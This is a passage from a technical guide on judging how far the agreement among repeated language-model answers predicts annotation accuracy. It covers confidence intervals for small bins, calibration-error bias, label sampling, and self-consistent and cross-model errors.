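Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, measured both kinds of stability on twelve tasks with up to 500 texts each. They ran one prompt 30 times through GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 0.1, then had a separate model paraphrase the prompt, mildly at first and then more freely. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which also corrects for chance, and used 0.8 as a rough sign of good agreement.

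Most tasks were highly stable when the same prompt was repeated. But for several of these tasks, including judging the tone of news articles and stances towards Donald Trump, agreement quickly fell below 0.8 or fluctuated widely even with mild rewording. The freer paraphrases sometimes changed the meaning of the instructions, so low agreement on those is weak evidence that the model is unstable.

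Some of the instability came from replies in the wrong format. When Barrie and colleagues removed these, agreement improved sharply on sorting survey answers by the respondent's most important political issue, but barely improved on predicting how people voted from profiles without their political views. The voting task was also the least stable under repetition, probably because the profiles contained too little information.

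Varying the input can also make agreement a better confidence signal. With eight calls per question, Khanbayov and Kurban found that agreement among answers to redrawn versions of a chart had an AUROC 0.06 to 0.16 higher than agreement among repeated answers to one chart. The comparison isn't exact, because the repeated answers used a temperature of 0.7 and the redrawn charts used 0.

The kind of variation matters. In one run of the same project, a software fault made every chart come from the same plotting program, so only details such as colours and fonts varied, and redrawing did worse than repetition by about 0.05. Later results showed that switching between plotting programs affected the models' answers more than any other change of style. For text classification, the equivalent is to vary things that could plausibly change the label, such as the order of the options or the wording of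 a definition, rather than punctuation.

With ten calls per item, a team could use five wordings of the prompt twice each. It could then compare answers to the same wording to see how much disagreement comes from random draws, and compare answers across wordings to see how much the phrasing adds. Two answers per wording provide little information about a single item, but over a few hundred items they would show whether to use further calls for more repeats or more wordings.

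## How many labelled items each bin needs

A bin's accuracy is estimated from its labelled items, so the estimate is unreliable when there are few of them. In the invented forum-post job, 243 of the 270 unanimous posts had the right label, so the true accuracy at that level is probably between 86% and 93%. Only ten posts split five to five. Five of those had the right label, which is consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 24% to 76%. Drawing more samples per post makes each agreement score more precise but does not increase the number of labelled posts.

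Low-agreement bins are usually small because models usually give the same answer each time. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) describes a model that read UK police incident logs five times and graded the evidence for each of four vulnerabilities, such as mental ill health, as none, weak, moderate or strong. The majority label was "none" in 13,104 of 15,400 classifications, and the vast majority of those were unanimous. The least stable label, "moderate", was the majority answer only 84 times. *Intersectional Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports on several models that answered each question 20 times. Of 2,758 combinations of model and question, 422 had an agreement score below 0.9. Llama-3 accounted for 72% of these, leaving about 119 for all the other models combined.

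### The Wilson interval

If 95% confidence intervals are calculated from repeated samples, 95% of them should contain the true value. The textbook interval is a ± 1.96 × √(a(1 − a)/n), where a is the observed accuracy and n is the support. Statisticians call it the normal approximation because it assumes that the errors in a follow a bell curve.

The 95% normal-approximation interval for a bin's accuracy, a, can give absurd results when the bin is small. If all three items in a bin are right, a(1 − a) is zero and the interval has no width, even though three items can't prove perfect accuracy. If one item in four is right, the interval runs from −17% to 67%.

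The textbook interval also misses the true value too often even when the results look sensible. If a bin has a true accuracy of 50% and only three of its 12 labelled items are right, the interval ends at 49.5%, just below the true value. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) calculates that, with 12 items and a true accuracy of 50%, the interval contains the true value only 85.4% of the time. A larger sample doesn't always help. When the true error rate is 0.5%, the interval contains it 94.5% of the time with 591 items but only 79.2% of the time with 592, because the interval calculated from a single observed error then stops just short of 0.5%.

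The textbook method takes its margin of error from the observed accuracy. When chance pushes that accuracy towards 0 or 1, the margin shrinks, although the estimate is now further from the truth. The Wilson interval avoids this by considering each possible true accuracy in turn. It keeps those that would make the observed result unsurprising, and it uses the margin that belongs to each one. With c right answers out of n, and z = 1.96 for a 95% interval, its two ends are

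(c + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√n / (n + z²) × √(a(1 − a) + z²/(4n))

The first term is the centre of the interval, which lies closer to 50% than the observed accuracy does. The gap between the two shrinks as n grows. For three right answers out of 12, the interval runs from 9% to 53%. With 12 items and a true accuracy of 50%, Wilson intervals contain the true value 96% of the time.

| Support | Interval if 70% are right | Interval if 90% are right |
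|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% to 89% | 60% to 98% |
| 20 | 48% to 85% | 70% to 97% |
| 50 | 56% to 81% | 79% to 96% |
| 100 | 60% to 78% | 83% to 94% |

With 20 items in each bin, a medium bin at 70% and a high bin at 90% have widely overlapping intervals.

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or the similar Jeffreys interval for samples of 40 or fewer. For larger samples, they suggest a shortcut that is nearly as good, which is to add two right answers and two wrong ones to the counts and then use the textbook formula. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, reach a similar conclusion for tests of language models. In their simulations with 100 questions, textbook 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, while Wilson intervals contained it close to 95% of the time even with far fewer questions.

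### Bins with no observed errors

A high-agreement bin may contain no errors among its labelled items. If the true error rate is e, the chance of seeing no errors in n items is (1 − e)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for e gives an upper limit of about 3/n, known as the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise conclude from a series of operations without a complication that the complication never happens.

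Thirty labelled items with no errors are therefore compatible with an error rate of up to 10%. To promise 99% accuracy in a bin, a team needs about 300 labelled items with no errors, or about 470 with one. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples of more than 30. For ten items with no errors, it gives an upper limit of 30%, while the exact limit is 26%.

### Four unstable answers on a neurology exam

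Two medical exam studies from 2023 show how much a result can depend on a few items. The models they tested are long out of date, so their accuracy figures no longer apply, but newer models present the same statistical problems.

Schubert, Wick and Venkataramani (2023), in *Performance of Large Language Models on a Neurology Board–Style Examination*, put 100 multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 50 times each. They called an answer highly reproducible if more than 75% of the 50 replies gave it. The intervals in the table are Wilson intervals calculated from their counts.

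| Model | Reproducibility | Right answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | High | 66 of 88 | 75% | 65% to 83% |
| GPT-3.5 | Low | 5 of 13 | 38% | 18% to 64% |
| GPT-4 | High | 78 of 96 | 81% | 72% to 88% |
| GPT-4 | Low | 1 of 4 | 25% | 5% to 70% |

Schubert and colleagues report that both differences are statistically significant (p = 0.02 and p = 0.04). The chi-squared test they used is unreliable with so few items, but the second difference is still significant (p = 0.03) under Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. So unstable answers were probably less accurate.

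The low-agreement groups are too small to show how much less accurate those answers are. GPT-4 had only four, and one more right answer would have doubled its accuracy on them from 25% to 50%. A user can't tell from an interval of 5% to 70% whether to discard such answers or only double-check them. The GPT-3.5 groups also add up to 101 questions instead of 100. If the extra question is in the low group, accuracy there becomes 4 of 12 (33%) or 5 of 12 (42%). The same error in the high group would change its accuracy by less than one percentage point.

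Schubert and colleagues suggest that reproducibility might help filter out invalid answers. For GPT-4, such a filter would have removed three wrong answers and left 18.

### One question on a Korean medicine exam

In *GPT-4 can pass the Korean National Licensing Examination for Korean Medicine Doctors*, Jang, Yun and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 each of 340 five-option questions seven times. They report the percentage of questions at each level of agreement and the accuracy at that level. They don't report the counts, but the percentages are precise enough to recover them. For example, 5.29% of 340 is 18 questions.

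The lowest level, where no option got more than two of the seven votes, contains only one question (0.29% of the total). Its reported accuracy is 28.57%, or two sevenths. Majority-vote accuracy on one question can only be 0% or 100%, so Jang and colleagues must have counted the share of individual responses that were right. The other levels confirm this, because their percentages match whole numbers of responses.

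| Matching answers out of 7 | Questions | Right responses | Share of responses right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 of 7 | 29% |
| 3 | 18 | 29 of 126 | 23% |
| 4 | 47 | 107 of 329 | 33% |
| 5 | 50 | 152 of 350 | 43% |
| 6 | 54 | 199 of 378 | 53% |
| 7 | 170 | 1,029 of 1,190 | 86% |

Accuracy seems to be higher at the lowest level than at the next one, but that comparison depends on a single question.

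Per-response accuracy is also lower than majority-vote accuracy at the middle levels. When six of seven answers match, a question has six correct responses if the majority answer is correct and at most one if it is wrong. The 54 questions at that level had 199 correct responses in total, which is possible only if the majority answer was correct for 29 to 33 of them. Majority-vote accuracy was therefore between 54% and 61%, compared with the reported per-response accuracy of 53%.

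The unanimous group doesn't have this problem, because all seven responses are right or wrong together. GPT-4 was right on 147 of the 170 unanimous questions, or 86% (interval 81% to 91%). Its majority answers were right on 225 questions overall, so they were right on 78 of the 170 questions with split votes, or 46% (interval 39% to 53%). Each group contains half the questions, so the gap of about 40 points is well established. The differences in accuracy among questions with two to six matching answers are much less certain.

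### How ECE hides small bins

ECE weights each bin's gap by the number of items in the bin, so a serious problem in a small bin barely changes it. If accuracy in the 50-item low bin of the invented 1,000-item example were 20% instead of 58%, the ECE would rise only from 0.096 to 0.115.

For risk-averse uses, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) suggests the maximum calibration error, which is the largest gap in any bin. This measure has the opposite weakness, because the largest gap often comes from the smallest bin. In the Korean exam, the lowest agreement level held only one question, and the right option tied for first with two votes. If a tie-break had picked that option, the level would have had an agreement score of 0.29 and an accuracy of 100%, and the gap of 0.71 would have been the maximum for the whole exam.

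Small bins also bias the ECE upwards. Suppose a score of 0.8 is perfectly calibrated, so that 80% of answers with that score are right in the long run. In a sample of ten such answers, the observed accuracy will be off by about 10 points on average. With 100 answers it will be off by about 3 points, and with 1,000 by about 1. ECE averages the absolute gaps, so these chance gaps don't cancel across bins, and a perfectly calibrated score appears miscalibrated.

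In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated data that resembled the output of an image classifier but was perfectly calibrated. They sorted 200 items at a time into 15 bins, repeated this a million times, and consistently measured a large error, although the true error was zero. This bias can also lead to bad decisions. For ten image classifiers, they used different error measures to choose among three calibration methods. The choice based on the usual ECE matched the choice based on a more careful estimate for three classifiers, and the choice based on their modified ECE matched it for seven.

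The modified version puts equal numbers of items in each bin and adds bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. Agreement scores have too many ties for equal bins, but a simpler solution is to give every possible score its own bin, which also removes the effect of arbitrary boundaries. That effect can be large enough to matter. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) reports that ECE changed by up to about 13% when the number of bins went from 10 to 20, because the confidence that GPT-5.2 stated in words was concentrated on a few values such as 95 and 100. With one bin per score, the main remaining problem is the upward bias from bins with few items.

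*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) corrects this bias for the squared version of calibration error. It subtracts a(1 − a)/(n − 1), an estimate of what chance contributes, from each bin's squared gap. The number of labels needed for an accurate estimate then grows with the square root of the number of bins instead of in proportion to it. The correction is undefined for a bin with a single item, because n − 1 is zero.

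The bias matters less when the true error is large. *The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured one model's ECE on random subsets drawn from 771 sentences that test for gender bias. The average fell only from 0.263 with 50 sentences to 0.240 with 500. The results varied five times as much between the subsets of 50 as between the subsets of 500, partly because two random subsets of 500 share most of their sentences. With samples that didn't overlap, the ratio would be closer to three.

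### Reporting and merging bins

The simplest remedy is to report each bin's number of labelled items, its number of right answers and its interval. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) leaves bins with fewer than 20 observations out of some charts. This prevents readers from misreading those bins, but showing the bins with their wide intervals also does that and keeps the data visible.

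It also helps to set the cut-points before looking at the accuracies, as Ren and colleagues did with their high, medium and low grades for clinical-trial figures. If five score levels have ten labelled items each and the true accuracy is 80% at all of them, there is still a 15% chance that at least one level will show an accuracy of 50% or less. A team that chooses its cut-points from the results will tend to put a boundary next to that level and conclude that agreement predicts errors.

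The team can merge bins that are too small, using a rule based on their counts, not their accuracies. Choi and colleagues merge neighbouring bins until each contains at least 25 outputs. In the Korean exam, this rule would combine the three lowest levels into one bin of 66 questions, with 30% of responses correct. The merged figure is more stable, but it averages questions with two, three and four matching answers, so it would change if a new exam had a different mix.

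### Shrinking towards the overall rate

Another option is to pull a small bin's accuracy towards the accuracy of all items, as if the bin contained m extra items with average results:

adjusted accuracy = (c + m × overall accuracy) / (n + m)

GPT-4 gave four unstable neurology answers, one of which was right, and its overall accuracy was 79%. The adjusted accuracy for those four answers is 52% if m = 4 and 70% if m = 20, so it depends mostly on m. With 50 right answers out of 200, m = 20 would raise the accuracy only from 25% to 30%.

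Statisticians disagree about how much outside information to add. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* favours using whatever is known, especially when an event has not yet occurred in the data, because supposedly neutral starting assumptions can lead to conflicting conclusions. Bowyer and colleagues prefer to start by assuming every accuracy is equally likely, since a more specific assumption is often hard to justify and can bias the result.

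Most items are unanimous, so the overall accuracy mainly reflects the high-agreement bin. Shrinking the low-agreement bin's estimate towards it assumes in advance that agreement makes little difference to accuracy, which is often the question under study. The accuracy of the same bin in an earlier, similar job is a better target.

### Related items count for less

All the intervals so far assume that the items are independent. The 1,190 responses to the unanimous Korean exam questions are not independent, because the seven responses to each question are either all correct or all wrong. Treating them as independent would give an interval of 84% to 88%, much narrower than the correct interval of 81% to 91%, which is based on the 170 questions.

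The same problem arises when items come from a common source, such as posts from one discussion thread or questions about one passage. A common approximation for the effective number of items is

n / (1 + (g − 1) × r)

where g is the number of items per group and r is the correlation between the results of two items in the same group. If 200 labelled posts come from 20 threads with ten posts each, and r is 0.2, they carry about as much information as 71 unrelated posts.

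Ding allowed for this in the audit of student-run experiments by resampling whole students to calculate intervals. Such corrections may not be enough when there are few items. In simulations with grouped questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the standard correction gave poor intervals for small samples. The only method they compared that worked at every sample size explicitly let accuracy vary between groups.

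### Labelling more low-agreement items

None of these remedies adds information about the low bin, which takes more labels. For a margin of d on either side of an accuracy a, the number needed is about

n = 1.96² × a(1 − a) / d²

To estimate an accuracy of around 70% to within 5 percentage points, a team needs 3.84 × 0.21 / 0.0025, or about 323 labelled items in the bin. If the bin holds 5% of all items, a random sample must contain about 6,450 items to include that many. A margin of 10 points needs only 81 labelled items in the bin, but still requires a random sample of about 1,600 items.

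The model's answers are available before anyone labels anything, so the team can pick 323 items at random directly from the low bin. In the job with 20,000 forum posts, a bin with 5% of the posts would hold 1,000. If the team cares only about this batch, about 245 labels are enough, because they cover a large share of the bin. Some bins are too small to sample this way. At the rate in the police logs, finding 323 "moderate" labels would take about 59,000 classifications.

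As in the example about threats, a team that labels extra items from one group must weight each group by its true size to estimate overall accuracy. If the low bin holds 5% of items, and accuracy is 70% there and 90% elsewhere, the weighted figure is 0.05 × 70% + 0.95 × 90% = 89%. A simple average over 323 labelled items from each group would give 80%. If each item has its own chance of being selected, the team weights each labelled item by one divided by that chance. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes that this keeps the estimate unbiased.

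The team also needs some labels from every bin. If people label the whole low bin but nothing else, the labels alone show only that overall accuracy is between 3.5% and 98.5%.

Even after reweighting, giving small bins extra labels makes the overall estimate less precise than spreading the same number of labels in proportion to bin size. Choi and colleagues tested this by repeatedly drawing 200 labels from GPT-5.5's answers to a large set of multiple-choice questions, grouped by the model's stated confidence. The typical error in estimated overall accuracy was 4.56 percentage points when they gave each group the same number of labels, and 2.46 points when they allocated labels in proportion to group size. A plain random sample would have an error of about 2.8 points, so equal allocation was worse than ignoring confidence. Proportional allocation suits a team that wants a single accuracy figure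 for the whole job, but a threshold that depends on the low bin's accuracy requires enough labels in that bin.

A second model could supply cheap extra labels, but people still have to measure how often it makes mistakes. Suppose a judge model accepts 95% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and accepts 78.5% of the answers in a bin. The bin's accuracy is then (0.785 − 0.40) / (0.95 − 0.40), or 70%. The two acceptance rates come from human labels, and dividing by their difference magnifies any error in them. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers, its verdicts were 84% accurate. But Choi and colleagues calculate that this method would need about four times as many human labels as having people check a random sample. Only 6 of 56 pairings of models saved human labels on the text questions, and none did on questions with images.

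## Whether wrong answers scatter or repeat

The high bin's accuracy is limited mainly by how often the model repeats the same mistake across samples of an item. Wrong answers that vary between samples split the vote and move the item to a lower bin, while a repeated wrong answer puts it in the high bin with a wrong label. Labelling more items gives a better estimate of the high bin's accuracy but doesn't raise it.

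Wrong answers often repeat because whatever the model gets wrong about an item affects every sample for that item. A model that mistakes a sarcastic review for praise will probably do so in all five samples.

### Two jobs with the same average accuracy

Suppose a model answers each item in a two-label task five times, and a single sample is right 80% of the time on average. In one case, every item has the same probability of a right answer, p = 0.8. In another, the model is usually right on 80% of the items (p = 0.95) and usually wrong on the other 20% (p = 0.2), which gives the same average, 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.80.

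| Split of five votes | Share of items, same p | Accuracy, same p | Share of items, two groups | Accuracy, two groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 32.8% | 99.9% | 68.5% | 90.4% |
| 4 to 1 | 41.6% | 98.5% | 24.6% | 66.7% |
| 3 to 2 | 25.6% | 80.0% | 6.9% | 39.5% |

The first job behaves like the panel of independent raters. In the second, about 619 of every 1,000 items get unanimous right answers (0.8 × 0.95^5, plus a negligible number from the misread items) and 66 get unanimous wrong ones (0.2 × 0.8^5). Unanimous answers are therefore right about 90% of the time, and their error rate is roughly a hundred times higher than in the first job.

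This can't be detected from the votes alone. If the model were right rather than wrong 80% of the time on the 200 misread items, every split would occur exactly as often, but unanimous answers would be right 99.99% of the time.

Formulas that use only the vote margin fail for the same reason. The version of the independent-rater formula in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) depends only on the majority's lead, so it gives a 10 to 5 vote the same confidence as a 5 to 0 vote. In the two-group job, a 10 to 5 majority would be right only about 2% of the time, because the model's answers almost never split that way on items it classifies well.

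Extra samples help if the model is less consistent in its wrong answers than in its right ones. In the two-group job, a label given by all twenty samples would be right 99% of the time, but only 29% of items would get twenty matching samples. If the model gave the same wrong label 95% of the time on the items it misreads, unanimous answers would be right about 80% of the time with either five samples or fifty.

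### Errors that every sample repeats

The worst case for an agreement filter is a self-consistent error, a wrong answer that the model repeats in every sample. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common these errors are on open-ended science and trivia questions. They took each model's answer at temperature 0 and, whenever it was wrong, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. They counted the error as self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing, and as inconsistent otherwise.

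In a comparison of nine Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with between 1 and 72 billion parameters, inconsistent errors became much less common as the models grew, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Larger models therefore make fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes pass an agreement filter.

Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy, which measures how widely sampled answers vary in meaning, on four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for inconsistent errors, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent errors.

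The low figures follow largely from the definition. A self-consistent error has matching samples, so a score based on those samples ranks it level with or above every right answer. If 90% of right answers also have matching samples, they tie with the error, and the other 10% rank below it. Ties count half, so the AUROC is 0.45.

The overall AUROC of agreement therefore depends on the mix of self-consistent and inconsistent errors. If half of a model's errors are self-consistent, with an AUROC of 0.45, and half are inconsistent, with an AUROC of 0.90, the AUROC for all errors is 0.675. That is close to the values on the four-option science questions in Ding's audit, although other mixes could produce the same value.

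The other methods that Tan and colleagues tried also did worse on self-consistent errors. The best was a small classifier trained to recognize errors from the model's internal activations. It had an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 when its training questions came from the same dataset as its test questions. It needs labelled examples and access to the model's internals, which companies rarely give.

These models date from 2024, but newer models also repeat some wrong answers. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) compares each answer from a DeepSeek model and Anthropic's Sonnet with three further samples. All three samples repeated the mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight. The mistakes included naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance. Seventeen errors are too few for a reliable rate, and three samples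 are a weak test of whether a mistake always repeats.

### The same model with reasoning on and off

Larger models differ from smaller ones in their training as well as their size, so Tan and colleagues couldn't tell what makes errors repeat. Althoubi's *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* isolates one possible cause, reasoning. Alibaba's Qwen3 models can answer with or without a chain of reasoning, using the same parameters, so any difference between the two settings comes from the reasoning. The study used an 8-billion and a 32-billion-parameter version, along with four models from other families. It took eight samples per problem from each model in each setting tested, on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks, for a total of 74,944 samples.

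Althoubi measures repetition with a collision index, the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of wrong samples for the problem, n_a is the number that gave wrong answer a, and the sum runs over the wrong answers. Suppose six of eight samples are wrong. If they split 4, 1, 1 over three wrong options, the index is 12/30 = 0.4. If they split evenly, it is 0.2, and if all six match, it is 1. The reported figure is an average over problems with at least two wrong samples. On a two-label task the index is always 1, because there is only one wrong label.

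The table gives the results for the two multiple-choice benchmarks. The last two columns show the share of problems on which at most three of the eight samples were right.

| Benchmark | Qwen3 version | Collision index, reasoning on | Collision index, reasoning off | Mostly wrong, reasoning on | Mostly wrong, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 8B | 0.77 | 0.65 | 34% | 47% |
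| GPQA Diamond (4 options) | 32B | 0.74 | 0.61 | 27% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 8B | 0.75 | 0.60 | 15% | 21% |
| MMLU-Pro (10 options) | 32B | 0.77 | 0.59 | 11% | 19% |

Even without reasoning, the wrong answers often repeated. If a model spread its errors evenly over the wrong options, two wrong answers to the same question would match a third of the time with four options and a ninth of the time with ten. They matched around 60% of the time on both benchmarks. Adding more options to a task therefore protects against unanimous errors much less than it would if the samples were independent raters.

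With reasoning on, wrong answers matched more often in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). The models also got fewer problems wrong, and the problems they still missed might have had more tempting wrong answers. Althoubi checked this by keeping only problems on which both settings produced at least two wrong samples. The index was still higher with reasoning in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by 0.09 to 0.13 on multiple choice. A fixed preference for certain option letters is an unlikely explanation, because the parameters and prompts were the same in both settings. But the result comes from only two sizes of one model family, and many of the individual differences are too uncertain to be conclusive on their own.

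### Why voting hardly suffers but the high bin might

More repetition among errors should make majority voting less useful, but the effect on accuracy was small. How the errors are distributed matters only when a minority of samples are right. For example, if three of eight samples are right, the right answer wins when the other five split 2, 2, 1 but loses when all five match. On problems where at least one sample but only a minority were right, majority voting picked the right answer 9.8% of the time for reasoning models and 14.4% for models without reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance.

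Reasoning also reduced the share of mostly wrong problems, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average over the ten comparisons. That is a factor of 2.7, though on multiple choice the factor was only 1.4 to 1.6. The two effects work against each other, and on a set of 500 maths problems they roughly balanced. Going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the remaining errors, whether or not the models reasoned. But on the other four benchmarks, voting removed 16% of the remaining errors with reasoning and 9% without.

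For a confidence score, the two effects don't cancel in the same way. An invented example with 1,000 questions shows the difference:

| | Reasoning off | Reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong majority answers | 200 | 120 |
| Of these, unanimous | 60 (30%) | 60 (50%) |
| Right majority answers | 800 | 880 |
| Of these, unanimous | 640 (80%) | 792 (90%) |
| Accuracy of unanimous answers | 91% | 93% |

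The model with reasoning is better overall, and its high bin is slightly more accurate. But a person who checks every split item finds only 60 of its 120 errors, compared with 140 of the 200 without reasoning, because the errors that reasoning removed were mainly on split items.

Althoubi doesn't give the accuracy of unanimous answers, so the size of this effect on real data is unknown. The AUROC of the agreement score is indirect evidence. With reasoning on, it fell on MMLU-Pro from 0.85 to 0.72 for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.87 to 0.77 for the larger one, but it hardly changed on GPQA Diamond. Switching on reasoning in an existing system will therefore probably reduce errors, but agreement may not find the same share of those that remain.

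### Confident mistakes on legal questions

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, examined wrong answers from two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, on five datasets. One was LegalBench, whose legal tasks include classifying whether a sentence from a court opinion overrules an earlier decision. Wrong answers on LegalBench were especially likely to have very high sampling confidence.

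To compute sampling confidence, they took up to 20 steps from a chain of reasoning, generated ten new continuations from the point before each step, and had a small model judge how many were consistent with the original step. They then averaged the results over those steps. This score differs from the agreement score because it measures whether the model would reason the same way again, which makes a repeated final answer more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

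"Very high" means the top quarter of all wrong answers on this measure, so a quarter of the errors would be in that group even if the models were unsure about everything. With the standard prompt, both models had their highest average sampling confidence on LegalBench across right and wrong answers, which may partly explain why confident errors are concentrated there. The finding is a reason to measure the high bin's accuracy on legal text separately, but it doesn't provide an error rate.

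One of their examples, from a set of short stories, shows how a wrong answer can repeat across samples. A character, Emily, moves a logbook from an aircraft's passenger cabin to the cockpit dashboard, and the question is where Charles would look for it. The expected answer is the cabin, where he believes it is. QwQ-32B gave the logbook's actual location, "cockpit", after three steps of reasoning, with a sampling confidence of 1.000. DeepSeek-R1-8B reached the right answer after 147 steps, with a confidence of 0.535. The wrong answer was easy to reproduce because the reasoning behind it was simple, while the longer reasoning behind the right answer had more steps at which a new sample could differ.

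### How often a second model repeats the mistake

If a model's repeated errors come from its own training, a different model might not share them. Tan and colleagues found that on the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error, Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time.

Ding found much more overlap on GPQA Diamond. Besides the result for Claude Sonnet 4.6, gpt-4.1 chose the same wrong option as Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of the 15 questions that both got wrong (67%, against 31% expected from unrelated errors), and the same one as Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12 (50%, against 27%), though the Opus result could be chance. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) reports similar figures for a larger set of image questions. When two of its three models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 64% to 74% of the time, against 26% or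 27% by chance.

These percentages have different denominators. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) separates how often two models are wrong together from how often they then give the same wrong answer. Suppose model A is wrong on 100 questions, model B is also wrong on 40 of them, and B gives A's wrong answer on 28 of those 40. Ding's measure divides 28 by 40, which gives 70%. A measure like Tan's divides 28 by all 100 of A's errors, including the 60 questions B got right, which gives 28%.

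Ding's results can be roughly converted to the second basis by assuming that gpt-4.1 was wrong on about 24 of the 46 questions in the comparison with Claude, in line with its accuracy in Ding's rerun. On that assumption, Haiku and Sonnet each repeated its mistake on about 42% of those 24 questions, and Opus on 25%. These rates are well above Tan and colleagues' 9.6%. Part of the gap comes from the type of question, since two models are more likely to choose the same one of three wrong options than to give the same wrong free-text answer. Tan and colleagues also required the second model to repeat the error consistently, whereas Ding compared only majority answers.

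Some shared errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In the image study, all usable answers agreed on an option other than the official one for 134 of 1,500 questions (8.9%), and the researchers treat these as candidates for human review. Cross-model agreement is therefore useful for finding bad reference labels, but overlap figures may overstate how often models share real mistakes.

### What the second model adds to a filter

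For two-label tasks, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same mistake. They asked pairs of models to judge true and false claims. If the models wrongly accept shares p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

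Suppose both models accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both accept the same 4% of them, so the second model disagrees with 80% of the first one's mistakes. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same 9.8%, and the second model disagrees with only 51% of the first one's mistakes.

That correlation is the average that Gorbett and colleagues found for pairs of models from the same family, using one method of reading verdicts from the models' internal activations. For pairs from different families it was 0.26, which would raise the exposed share in this example to 59%. In their data, choosing models from different families made little difference to the number of shared mistakes. Both models accepted 9.8% of false claims when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a second method of reading the activations,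 the figures were 8.4% for the same family and 8.9% for different families. When the researchers used the models' written answers and corrected for a tendency to say yes, up to 37% of the claims that both models accepted were false.

A second model can still improve a high bin. In the two-group job, suppose it disagrees with half of the 66 unanimous errors and a tenth of the 619 unanimous right answers. If those 95 items went to people, the roughly 590 labels left would be 94% accurate instead of 90%. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) reports a related benefit on multiple-choice exam questions. In 12 of 15 pairings, signals from a second model that reads the first one's answer separated right answers from wrong ones better than the first model's own entropy did.

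The gains shrink as a team adds more models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) compares a panel's accuracy with that of simulated votes that are independent after accounting for each item's difficulty. The panel's nine models contributed about as much information as two independent ones.

The second model's accuracy probably matters more than its maker. Tan and colleagues used several models to help find self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B. Adding a model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC from 0.825 to 0.836 if it was another Qwen and to 0.845 if it was a Llama. With models of 70 billion parameters or more, the AUROC was 0.869 for Qwen and 0.879 for Llama. However, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that errors are more closely correlated between accurate models, as well as between models from the same developer.

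Tieman and Markou suggest choosing models by how differently they write. They compared 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, using a measure based on how well two texts compress together. Pairs that differed more shared fewer wrong answers on all ten benchmarks, although the relationship was modest. When groups of five models chosen this way decided by majority vote, they made about 10% fewer wrong decisions than equally capable groups. The method needs no labels, but a team with a few hundred labelled items can measure the overlap in errors directly.

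### Mistakes that come from the task itself

Models from different companies can also make the same error because they were given the same prompt. In *NepPlural* (2026), GPT, Gemini and Claude assigned personas to the writers of Nepali comments about migration. When the prompt required a persona for every comment, the models agreed with each other but matched the human annotators poorly, with an average F1 score of about 0.5 (F1 accounts for both missed and false assignments, and 1 is perfect). When the models could decline to choose, the scores rose to between 0.75 and 0.86.

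The models did fairly well on comments where both human annotators chose a persona, with forced labels scoring between 0.83 and 0.88. Their main error was assigning a persona to comments that showed none. More samples or another model would not have revealed this error, because every answer came from the same restricted list. A team can reduce the risk by including an option such as "none of these" and checking some unanimous items by hand.

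Asking the opposite question can expose some repeated errors without any labels. Gorbett and colleagues paired each claim with one that must be false if the first is true, such as "61 is below 72" and "61 is above 72". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. In a classification task, separate prompts could ask whether a post contains a threat and whether it contains no threat.

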